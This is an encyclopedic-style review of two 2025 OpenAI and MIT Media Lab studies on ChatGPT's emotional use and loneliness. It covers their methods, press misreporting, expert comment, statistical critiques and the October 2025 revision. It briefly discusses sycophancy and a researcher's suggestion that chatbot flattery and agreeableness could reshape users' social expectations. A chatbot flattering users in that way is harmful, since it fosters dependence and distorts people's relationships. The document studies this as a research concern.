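# Reception and criticism of Michael Lampe's OpenAI studies on ChatGPT and emotional well-being

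## What the two studies did and reported in March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked papers on the emotional use of chatbots. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to analyse millions of real ChatGPT conversations and surveyed some users. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks under randomly assigned conditions. They tracked participants' loneliness, social lives and attachment to the chatbot. Both papers were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Journalists and outside researchers responded within days, critics disputed parts of the method, and Fang, Liu and colleagues changed their main result that October. The papers have since figured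 in debates about companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship or romance, and about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users.

Michael Lampe of OpenAI is an author of both studies. In the platform study, Lampe is one of four primary authors, all from OpenAI, and seven MIT Media Lab researchers are contributing authors. The trial lists the seven MIT researchers first, followed by the same four from OpenAI. Phang and colleagues describe contributions only by institution. The OpenAI authors built the classifiers and analysed the platform data, the MIT authors advised on the survey questions, and the two teams designed, ran and analysed the trial together. This gives no basis for crediting or blaming Lampe in particular for any one choice, and most commentators address the papers or the two institutions instead.

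### The platform study

To protect users' privacy, Phang and colleagues had a language model read the conversations instead of OpenAI staff. They wrote a set of 25 prompts, called EmoClassifiersV1, each containing one narrow question about a conversation for the model to answer with yes, no or unsure. They used the prompts to detect affective cues, meaning signs of emotion or attachment, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

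The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty are more specific. Twelve look at the user's messages, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional talk. Six look at the chatbot's messages, such as whether it claims to be sentient, and two look at an exchange between them. Each specific classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of those is positive. Otherwise the program records a "no" without running it. This saves a great deal of computing, since many conversations have little emotional content, but a cue goes uncounted if the broad classifiers miss the conversation containing it.

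The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics about groups of people and do not guarantee that any single label is correct. They ran roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, about a dozen per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the announcement that the two institutions wrote together, gives a figure of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The nearest number in the paper is the count of classifications, so the announcement's figure probably doesn't mean 40 million separate chats.

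The study centred on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking with ChatGPT aloud in real time, because the researchers expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. Anyone who ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users by messages sent on any day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of people who used the same mode. Both groups consisted of voice users, so neither represents ChatGPT's users as a whole.

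In mid-November 2024, a pop-up invited people in both groups to answer eleven questions. It drew 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the comparison group and 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking with it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority in either group held those views. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress at the thought of a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality.

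The groups differed more clearly in their conversations. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then looked at the variation among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users almost never showed the cue, often in under 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in at least half of their conversations.

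Even among people selected for talking to ChatGPT a lot, emotional use was concentrated in a few. OpenAI and the Media Lab called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage". That is a fair description of conversations, but it gives little indication of how many people are involved. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, and the researchers did not try to convert their rates into a headcount, which would have been hard to do from a sample of the heaviest voice users.

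The team also followed the heavy users over three months, fitting a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations with a given cue. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or sloped down, and a few sloped up. The team could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those few people's lives had caused the increase. For about 400 users, the team could match survey answers to conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affective cues, which is some reassurance that the classifiers detect something real.

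### The trial

Platform data could not show whether ChatGPT changes how people feel. OpenAI knew little about its users' circumstances, and Phang and colleagues held that nobody should be part of an experiment on emotional well-being without consent. The two teams therefore recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service for finding study participants, and offered $100 for completing the month. Of these, 981 (39%) completed it. To do so, they had to fill in all the main questionnaires, never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in the assigned mode.

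Each participant received a special ChatGPT account and was told to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The two voices differed by a few lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The model was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" in the engaging voice and "formal, composed, and efficient" in the neutral one. Participants were also randomly assigned a daily personal topic (such as a treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting) or no topic. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types produced nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each and 99 in the smallest.

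Beyond the daily task, participants could use the account as much as they liked. Those assigned to a voice condition could also type, because the platform could not prevent it.

All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can compare different ways of using ChatGPT but can't compare using it with not using it. The researchers listed this gap among the things they would fix.

The four outcomes were self-report measures, scores built from people's own answers to a questionnaire:

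| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | A high score means | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form | 1 to 4 | feeling more isolated | start of the study |
| Socialising | Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | 0 to 5 | more contact with family and friends | start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, short form | 1 to 5 | needing the chatbot, and distress when separated from it | end of week 1 |
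| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | excessive or compulsive use that does harm | end of week 1 |

The last column affects how the results should be read. It makes little sense to ask people about dependence on a chatbot before they have used the assigned one, so the baseline for those two scores already includes a week of use. The dependence questionnaire comes from research on relationships between people, and its criteria include intense longing for a partner.

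Average loneliness and socialising barely changed during the study. In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that both fell, each with a coefficient of −0.02 per week. Over four weeks that is a drop of about 0.08 points, on a loneliness scale that spans three points and a socialising scale that spans five. The study had no chatbot-free group, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The time of year could have caused them, or the habit of answering questions about one's feelings.

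The result that looked best for ChatGPT came from comparing voice with text. After controlling for how long people used the chatbot, users of both voices showed less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than text users. However, people who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than text users. Phang and colleagues are hard to follow on this point because they credit voice with better outcomes "when controlling for usage duration", then add that the difference mostly disappears "when taking usage duration into account". The joint announcement is clearer, associating voice with better well-being in brief use and with worse outcomes in prolonged daily use. The engaging voice did not leave people worse off than the neutral voice or text, though it might seem the riskier design.

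Conversation type also had mixed effects. With time again held constant, people given personal topics ended up lonelier than people with no set topic, but they were less dependent and had less problematic use. These differences were no longer statistically significant at longer usage. OpenAI and the Media Lab reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. That result is odd if intimate talk is assumed to create attachment, and it is a reason to be cautious about drawing simple conclusions from the trial.

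Across all conditions, Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse scores on all four outcomes, with more loneliness, less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use. Each coefficient they reported is the difference in score associated with one standard deviation more daily use, measured in minutes. When Phang and colleagues sorted participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use.

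Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, so even the heaviest user spent less than half an hour a day with it. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for several hours a day.

### Assigned conditions and chosen usage

The trial assigned participants to voice or text at random, so its results for voice and text rest on a different kind of evidence from its results for time. In a preliminary look at 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. That difference alone does not show that speaking to a chatbot makes people emotional, and it did not reappear in the trial. There was no clear evidence of more affective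 cues with voice, and the chatbot produced more cues in text than with either voice.

Their explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose the voice mode. Voice and text users on the platform therefore already differed from each other. Random assignment places people in groups regardless of how lonely or talkative they are. With enough people in each group, such traits even out, so researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the condition.

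Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, beyond a five-minute minimum, rather than being randomly assigned a length of time. The link between long use and poor scores therefore has the same weakness as the link between voice and emotion on the platform. Long use may have made people withdraw, or people who were already withdrawing may have turned to ChatGPT. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week could easily have seen fewer people and chatted more, with neither causing the other.

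Participants who socialised less at the start did go on to use ChatGPT somewhat more, though the correlation was only −0.09. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socialising was stronger, at −0.217, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting level, and longer use still predicted less socialising at the end. This makes prior isolation less likely to explain the whole effect, but the adjustment can't account for what happened to people during the month. In their announcement, OpenAI and the Media Lab described the results on extended daily use as correlations, "while not causal".

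The evidence for the advantage of voice is only partly experimental. Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice, but the advantage appeared when the researchers held minutes of use constant, and minutes depended partly on the mode: text users averaged 4.35 a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Some of that gap may come from how the time was estimated. Phang and colleagues couldn't directly measure how long people spent typing, so they counted the time between one message and the next if it was under a minute, and otherwise assumed 15 seconds. A participant who took two minutes to write a question was therefore counted as spending 15 seconds on it. They used the same formula for speech to keep the modes comparable, but acknowledged that it could understate text use in particular. The first version's case for voice depends on the adjustment for minutes, and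 reporters and outside experts had that version in the spring, months before the researchers replaced it.

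## How the press and outside experts responded in spring 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the papers on Friday, 21 March 2025, and the first articles appeared the same day. More followed over the next week, many of them on technology sites. Reporters took three main messages from the research: heavy ChatGPT use goes along with loneliness, ChatGPT makes people lonely, and few people use it emotionally.

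### Links, causes and addiction

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* (2025) was the most careful early report. It opened by saying that higher use "may correspond with" more loneliness and less time with other people. It later added that it was unclear how much chatbots make people lonely and how much they worsen the feelings of people already prone to loneliness. The chatbot does harm in both cases, and Bloomberg left out the possibility that lonely people might use ChatGPT more without it affecting their loneliness.

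Other headline writers implied a cause. Nolan's (2025) article for Fortune, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, said that frequent use "may be linked" to loneliness and quoted the trial's abstract, which reports only a correlation. Nolan also described personal conversations as "correlated with" loneliness, although the researchers had randomly assigned who would get personal topics. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore stronger for topics than for frequency, but Fortune used bolder language about frequency.

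Other headlines also suggested a firmer conclusion than the reporters had reached. In *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, which the MIT Media Lab reposted, the writer called it "unclear" whether the chatbot was to blame. The radio programme Marketplace interviewed Fang under the title *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, but Fang said the matter was complicated.

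A newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, carried the opposite message. The subtitle of *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* said that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". This had some basis, because average loneliness fell slightly in the first version of the trial. Writers could report relief based on the average or harm based on the heaviest users, but the trial had no chatbot-free group to check either claim against.

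In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Casey Newton correctly wrote that the studies did not show heavy use directly causing loneliness. Newton then reversed the direction of cause, writing that the studies suggest lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with bots. New Atlas' *Heavy ChatGPT use tied to loneliness and emotional dependence* gave the same interpretation and quoted Newton's newsletter.

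It has some support, since Phang and colleagues found that trial participants who rated themselves lonelier at the start showed more affective cues in their conversations. But that finding is about how people talked to ChatGPT, and it doesn't explain why people who used it for longer ended the month lonelier than others with the same starting score.

Several writers used the stronger language of addiction. Tech.co had the bluntest headline, *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*. VICE published *People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It*, and eWEEK ran Johnivan's (2025) *Feeling Addicted to ChatGPT?*. In *Something Bizarre Is Happening to People Who Use ChatGPT a Lot*, Al-Sibai wrote for Futurism that the heaviest users were becoming dependent on the chatbot "or even addicted".

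The word "addiction" came from the researchers, who define problematic use as "indicators of addiction", including preoccupation and withdrawal symptoms. Al-Sibai quoted this definition, but neither Al-Sibai nor Tech.co mentioned how low the scores were. After one week, Fang and colleagues recorded an average of 1.20 for problematic use and 1.45 for emotional dependence, on scales where the lowest possible score is 1. Longer use was associated with higher scores, but most participants started near the minimum, and a raised questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

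### "Rare" conversations and rare people

Most of these reporters said that emotional use is uncommon, but several changed a finding about conversations into one about people. OpenAI and the Media Lab had written that affective cues were absent from the vast majority of conversations. Bloomberg referred instead to "very few people", while Al-Sibai and Tech.co wrote that the vast majority of people surveyed didn't engage emotionally.

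The survey does not support that. Heavy users and the comparison group both said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. Counting conversations also obscures people who confide in ChatGPT only occasionally. Someone who confides in it about a divorce once a month but asks it for recipes every evening adds very little to the share of emotional conversations.

Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* used the same finding to reassure readers that the trial's worrying results were "not exactly widespread outside a small group of power users". But the researchers had not recruited heavy users for the trial. Participants averaged about five minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the link between time spent and poor scores came from comparing them with one another.

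### Mistakes about the data

The most common factual error was about whose conversations OpenAI had analysed. In MIT Technology Review, Williams (2025) described close to 40 million interactions and then a survey of the 4,076 users "who'd had those interactions". Platformer attributed more than 4 million conversations, which would be nearly a thousand each, to the same 4,076 people, "who had agreed to participate". New Atlas repeated Platformer's claim.

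In fact, 4,076 is the number of replies to the pop-up survey. Survey respondents volunteered, but OpenAI's software classified conversations from heavy users and the comparison group whether or not they replied. The error therefore makes the platform study look like research on volunteers. Newton's total does have a source in an early copy of the platform study, whose abstract gives "over 4 million conversations". The current text gives over 3 million.

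Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* made a more serious mistake in reporting that OpenAI had "turned over" almost 40 million interactions to researchers at MIT. That would have given the university private chats from people who had never dealt with it. According to OpenAI, its own team ran the analysis, and the automated process returned only the labels and kept none of the text.

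Some writers confused the two studies. ZME Science's *If you use ChatGPT a lot this study has some concerning findings* described a single "tightly controlled 28-day experiment" covering over 40 million interactions, which presented OpenAI's observational data as experimental. Engadget said OpenAI's study lasted 28 days, but that was the length of the trial, and OpenAI followed its heavy users for three months. heise online's *OpenAI study* took "affective" as a clinical term and said the research was about affective disorders. The researchers meant emotional engagement, and none of the trial's four outcomes measured mental illness.

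### Mistakes about the results

Engadget reported that the bad effects were milder with voice, "particularly if ChatGPT spoke in a neutral tone". In *Is ChatGPT making us lonely?* for Tom's Guide, Coombes made the same claim about emotional dependence. The trial's first version contradicts that claim. With time held constant, the engaging voice had a larger advantage over text on dependence than the neutral voice did. The neutral voice was ahead only on loneliness, by 0.01. In longer use, the neutral voice had the worse results.

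The mistake may come from the abstract, where the advantages of voice "diminished at high usage levels, especially with a neutral-voice chatbot". A hurried reader could easily take "especially" to apply to the advantages rather than to their decline.

Gizmodo got its headline finding backwards, claiming that people who were lonely before the study "felt worse after it was over". Fang and colleagues reported that people who began with high loneliness scores had somewhat lower ones at the end, but cautioned that this could be regression to the mean. An unusually high score is often high partly by chance, so the same person tends to score nearer the average next time. People who started lonely were still lonelier than other participants after four weeks, and Gizmodo seems to have mistaken that difference between people for a worsening over time.

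Even good reports contained smaller errors. Bloomberg wrote that people who attach strongly to others and trust the chatbot more were more likely to be both lonely and dependent on it. In the trial, a tendency towards attachment predicted loneliness, while trust in the chatbot predicted dependence. Nolan reported the two findings separately.

Williams emphasised differences by gender. Women socialised slightly less than men after four weeks with the chatbot, and participants assigned a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent. Both results are in the trial paper, but Fang and colleagues call those analyses exploratory and ask for controlled follow-up studies, a caution Williams did not pass on. The trial's two preregistered questions concerned voice and conversation type. When researchers examine many personal traits, some will match an outcome by chance.

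Readers' chances of learning how provisional the research was depended heavily on which article they opened:

| Article | Warned that the cause was uncertain | Mentioned the lack of peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Yes | Yes |
| Williams | No | Indirectly: OpenAI planned to submit both papers to journals |
| Platformer | Yes | No, but reported the need for replication |
| Nolan | Only by writing "linked" and "correlated" | No |
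| Al-Sibai | No | No |
| Gizmodo | Partly: noted the missing control group | No |
| Engadget | Partly: noted the missing control group | Yes |
| Coombes | No | Yes |
| New Atlas | Partly: called for more specific research | Yes |
| Tech.co | Only by writing "correlation" | No |

### Comments from outside experts

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, gave the most substantial independent comment on the method. Devlin told Williams that the researchers had been very clear about the studies' limitations and called access to this much data "incredible". Devlin was not surprised that emotional use looked rare, since OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a productivity tool, but added that people use it as a companion anyway.

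Devlin cautioned that researchers build classifiers to look for certain things, and "what that actually means to someone's life is really hard to extrapolate". People may also feel emotions that never show up in the record. A person who has just lost a job might ask for help with a CV in neutral words, and no classifier would register distress. Classifiers can also err in the opposite direction, since a message asking for comfort triggers them whether the writer has a dozen close friends or none. The labels can therefore measure how often certain kinds of talk occur, but not whether the talk did anyone good or harm.

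The Guardian published comments from two other academics on 25 March. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey warned that the long-term effects of chatbots on people are unknown. Theodore Cosco of the University of Oxford considered the concerns about heavy use valid but thought that chatbots could also bring benefits. The four-week trial was too short to measure the long-term effects Rogoyski raised, and OpenAI acknowledged that meaningful changes in well-being may take longer to appear. The trial also had no chatbot-free group, so it couldn't show whether chatbots bring the benefits Cosco suggested.

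In late May, Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher who studies norms between people and AI, suggested how dependence might develop. Reinecke told AI Frontiers, for *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), that people often bring in their own experiences when they sympathise with someone, whereas a chatbot "just listens". Users may therefore feel better heard by a chatbot than by other people, and may come to expect the same agreeableness and flattery from friends. Reinecke also thought that the human tendency to see machines as people runs deep and would be hard to override. This is a plausible account of how heavy use could gradually damage a person's social life, but neither study tested it. The trial measured how much contact people had with family and friends, not what they expected from them.

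### What the researchers told reporters

The researchers were often more cautious than the people writing about them. Fang told Bloomberg that the team was wary of anyone concluding that more chatbot use will necessarily have negative consequences. Fang's reasons were that the trial had no group without a chatbot and that the team "didn't control for the amount of time" people spent as a main factor. The paper does report many results that control for time, so Fang presumably meant that participants chose how long to use the chatbot and the researchers adjusted for this only afterwards.

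Two months later, Fang told AI Frontiers that it was still unclear whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots more or heavier use makes them lonelier. Fang wanted future studies to include a comparison group without AI and to look more closely at people with severe loneliness or depression. Fang was also concerned that using a chatbot puts you "in your own little bubble", whereas people who play online games or use social media are still dealing with other people.

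Phang told Williams that much of the work was preliminary and that the aim was to start a conversation about what researchers can measure. Phang described the findings to Platformer as "correlations from a preliminary study" and said other studies would have to replicate them before anyone could treat them as definitive. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT told Newton that the team didn't want people to conclude that chatbots in general are good or bad, because the outcome depends on a chatbot's design and how people use it.

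Journalists disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Newton thought the company deserved "real credit" for funding and publishing research that might reflect badly on its own product, and contrasted this with Meta's record. Gizmodo was more suspicious, arguing that if lonely people are the ones who get hooked, a company that charges by the month has a financial reason to keep them lonely and can use this kind of research to identify them. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told Platformer that ChatGPT was mainly a tool for work, but that the research was meant to "nudge the industry" towards considering well-being as companies design more chatbots to be companions.

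Phang and Agarwal spoke for the OpenAI side in these interviews. The articles with the fullest comments from the researchers, in Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review, Platformer and AI Frontiers, include none from Lampe.

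## Objections to the methods and the revised result of October 2025

The researchers who ran the two studies were the first to raise many of the objections to them. Phang and colleagues listed the trial's main limits and mentioned further weaknesses in footnotes and appendices. Some of these would make ChatGPT's effects look smaller than they are, while others could produce an apparent effect where there is none. Their list omits the most serious problem, which is how the first version of the trial paper compared voice with text. The revised version did not retain that comparison.

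### The survey and the classifiers

Phang and colleagues warn of selection bias because users chose whether to answer the pop-up survey. They add in a footnote that OpenAI could show the survey only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Heavy voice users who never opened the website could not respond, so the survey can't show whether they were unusually attached to the chatbot.

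Self-report matters more in the trial, where all four outcomes are questionnaire scores. People asked about their dependence on a chatbot may start to look for it in themselves, or give the answer they think the researchers expect. However, the researchers calculated usage from participants' accounts instead of asking them to estimate it, so exaggerated questionnaire answers could not create a false link between usage and loneliness. They had no comparable check on how much participants socialised.

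The classifiers are more likely to flag long conversations. In the trial data, the program checked each message separately and marked the whole conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of neutral messages would flag about 10% of neutral conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

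Phang and colleagues tested for this by rescoring the conversations. In place of a yes or no, they calculated the chance that K messages drawn at random from a conversation of N messages would include at least one of its m positive ones:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If K is 10, a conversation of 40 messages with a single positive one scores 0.25 instead of 1. The heaviest users scored relatively lower after this correction, but the overall pattern was similar, so conversation length alone does not explain the link between heavy use and affective cues.

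The three-month tracking on the platform is weaker because it began only on the day a user first ranked among the top 1,000. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their results. The tracking missed any growth in emotional use in the weeks before that day, and use is likely to decline after any peak. The mostly flat or falling trends are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

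### Short, light and assigned use

The trial was short, and Phang and colleagues expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, since people mostly seek it out themselves. The trial's results give some support for this. In the top tenth of participants by usage, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic, and among people with no set topic, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as usage rose. The short duration and the assigned conditions both make the trial more likely to miss a real effect, so finding no difference between the conditions is weak evidence that any of them is safe.

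Three OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that colleagues had considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. Whether it was too small depends on the question. Its 981 participants are a reasonable number for comparing average scores between voice and text. But the heaviest-using tenth is about 98 people, or eleven per condition if spread evenly, which is far too few to find out whether a particular voice or topic harms heavy users.

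Phang and colleagues call a group without a chatbot a "trivial baseline that we lack". Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* and found no significant overall effect on social health among 183 people over 21 days.

The topic comparison also used a poor baseline. The first version compared personal topics with open-ended conversations, in which participants could talk about anything, including their feelings, and those given the engaging voice drifted towards small talk. Comparing personal topics with practical ones would have given a cleaner contrast.

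### Dropouts and the missing first week

Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study. They may have left because they found the chatbot tedious or upsetting, or because they had become too busy for a daily task. Random dropout would only have made the estimates less precise. But if people who wanted warmth left the neutral-voice group and stayed in the engaging-voice group, the remaining groups would differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. The groups were similar in size at the end, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still have differed in the kinds of people they contained.

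The completion rules add to the problem. The researchers counted only participants who had held at least ten conversations in the assigned mode, so they selected people partly by how they had responded to their condition. The revised version has the same weakness because it uses the same 981 people.

The recruitment company, CloudResearch, gives a much higher retention figure, "above 80% throughout", in *How OpenAI Ran a Month-Long Study with a Thousand Participants*. If 981 people were 80% of the starting group, that group had about 1,226 members, less than half of those recruited. CloudResearch may have started counting later, perhaps once people had begun the daily tasks, but it doesn't explain the figure. Because its article is marketing material, the researchers' 39% is the safer number.

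The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, which could have hidden an effect entirely. If, for example, the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.2 points in the first week and then had no further effect, a model that adjusts for the week-one score would find no difference between the voices. The researchers asked participants about their earlier use of ChatGPT before the study began, but frequency of use does not measure attachment, so the answers cannot replace a starting score for dependence.

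### What a correlation of −0.217 can show

The strongest evidence against heavy use is the correlation of −0.217 between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in socialising. Squaring it gives 0.047, hence the figure of about 5% of the variation between people. The other 95% is associated with other factors, including errors in the questionnaire.

If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of this size would mean that, of two participants picked at random, the heavier user's socialising changed for the worse compared with the other's about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. With 981 participants, such a correlation is very unlikely to be a fluke, but it would be a poor way to predict what will happen to any one user.

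The correlation cannot show which causes which, but the starting scores allow a partial check on whether people who were already isolated simply used ChatGPT more. Three correlations are enough to carry it out:

| Correlation between | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting level of socialising and usage | −0.09 |
| Starting level of socialising and its change | −0.069 |
| Usage and change in socialising | −0.217 |

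People who started with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more, but their socialising also tended to rise slightly, possibly through regression to the mean. That would make the change in heavy users' socialising over the month look slightly better. Holding the starting score constant therefore strengthens the negative correlation between use and socialising slightly, from −0.217 to about −0.225, so existing isolation, as the questionnaire measured it, does not explain the link.

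The regressions by Fang and colleagues agree. They predicted each person's final score from the starting score and daily usage, and it may seem that they should have predicted the change instead. It would have made no difference:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × usage

Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives:

change = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × usage

The coefficient for usage, c, is the same in both equations.

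A short questionnaire measures isolation imperfectly, so adjusting for the score still removes only part of the difference between people, whichever equation is used. To find out whether more chatting reduces socialising, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of chatting at random.

### Why adjusting for usage misled

A second problem in the first version was that Fang and colleagues also controlled for time spent with ChatGPT when they compared the assigned conditions. Adjusting for differences between groups is sound if those differences existed before the experiment, but usage was a post-treatment variable, meaning it was measured after random assignment and the assignment may have changed it. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes averaged by people given text.

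Adjusting for such a variable can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose, for example, that voice has no influence on loneliness but makes everyone chat two minutes longer each day. Suppose also that people who have a bad month become lonelier and chat two minutes longer.

| | Ordinary month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Voice | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

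Random assignment puts about the same share of people who have a bad month in each group, so a plain comparison correctly finds no difference between voice and text. But among people who chatted for six minutes, all the text users had a bad month and all the voice users had an ordinary one. Comparing only these people makes voice appear to protect against loneliness, even though it has no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct this, because the bad month came later.

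The first version found that, at equal usage, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. The same pattern would appear if voice had no effect, though this does not prove that the result was an illusion. The rough estimate of typing time may have added to the distortion, since text users who seemed to match voice users in minutes had probably spent longer with ChatGPT.

Adjusting for usage also makes the result less useful to a company deciding whether to offer a voice mode. If voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, comparing users at equal minutes removes that harm from the result. The company needs to know the total effect of offering voice, including the effect of any extra use.

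### The revised version

On 2 October 2025, the researchers replaced the paper with a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). It leaves usage out of the main models and compares the groups as assigned. In the new abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

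| First version, March 2025 | Revised version, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| At equal usage, voice users were less lonely and dependent than text users, with less problematic use | No significant effect of voice or text |
| With long use, the neutral voice went with less socialising and more problematic use | No longer a main result |
| At equal usage, personal topics went with more loneliness but less dependence and problematic use | No significant effect of conversation type |
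| Longer daily use went with worse scores on all four outcomes | Kept, as a link with voluntary use |

The researchers posted the new version without a comment explaining why they had changed the analysis. The post-treatment problem would be a good reason, but they have not publicly said it was their reason. The new analysis is also closer to the question they registered before the trial. They had asked whether people given the engaging voice would differ from people given text or the neutral voice, and had not mentioned equal usage.

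The finding that personal conversations were associated with lower emotional dependence is the hardest to reconcile with the new abstract, which reports no effect overall. The first version compared conversation types at equal usage, so the difference may disappear without that adjustment. Even if it remains, it should be treated with caution, because comparing two modes with text and two conversation types with open-ended chat on four outcomes each makes sixteen comparisons. If none of the conditions had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold. A single result on dependence is therefore compatible with the new abstract, and another trial could test it.

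A non-significant result does not show that voice and text are equally good for people. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Adjusting for starting scores raises that chance. A large average effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely, at least among people who finish such a study, but the comparison could easily have missed a small effect or one confined to a few vulnerable users.

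Some accounts of the trial do not reflect the correction. Phang and colleagues still summarise the first version's results. In June 2026, OpenAI's summary still stated that personal conversations went with more loneliness and that non-personal ones tended to increase dependence. The MIT Media Lab's copy still had the old findings on voice and topics in July. Anyone who starts with the institutions' plain-language account, as most journalists would, learns of effects that the researchers no longer report in their abstract.

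### Peer review, funding and access to the data

OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that it planned to submit both papers to peer-reviewed journals. Neither appears to have been published in one by December 2026. In September 2026, MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing* listed the trial under its revised title, still dated 2025 and without a journal. Journals can take well over a year to publish a paper, so this does not show that a journal rejected either one.

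The lack of peer review mattered here because adjusting for a post-treatment variable is a well-known error, and a good referee might have caught it before the result for voice reached the press. Instead, the first version stood for six months. Peer review also misses errors, though, and the researchers did replace their own headline result, which many people who post preprints never do.

A separate concern is OpenAI's conflict of interest. The company makes ChatGPT, and four of its employees, including Lampe, co-wrote both papers. It also paid the participants, according to CloudResearch's *OpenAI's 28-Day Study on Connect*. At $100 for each person who finished, the total was at least $98,100. The conflict comes from the company's position and is not evidence that any of the four acted improperly. However, the company could influence the research without falsifying anything, by choosing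 which questions to ask, which results to emphasise and whether to publish.

Several safeguards limit that freedom in the trial, though none removes it. The researchers registered their two main questions and four outcomes in advance, after a pilot with about 100 people, so they could not quietly replace loneliness with an outcome that looked better. Registration did not fully determine the analysis, however, since the same questions and data led to different answers in March and October. An independent ethics board approved the trial, but its job was to protect the participants, and its approval is not an endorsement of the statistics.

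The platform study is harder to check. OpenAI released the prompts for the 25 classifiers and for a later set of 53, so other researchers can read them and try them on their own conversations. They cannot rerun them on the 3 million conversations that OpenAI used or inspect the internal examples that it used to test the classifiers. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy depends on the model that runs the prompts. Privacy is a good reason to keep the conversations closed, but readers then have to trust OpenAI for the claim that emotional use is rare, the platform finding most convenient for the company.

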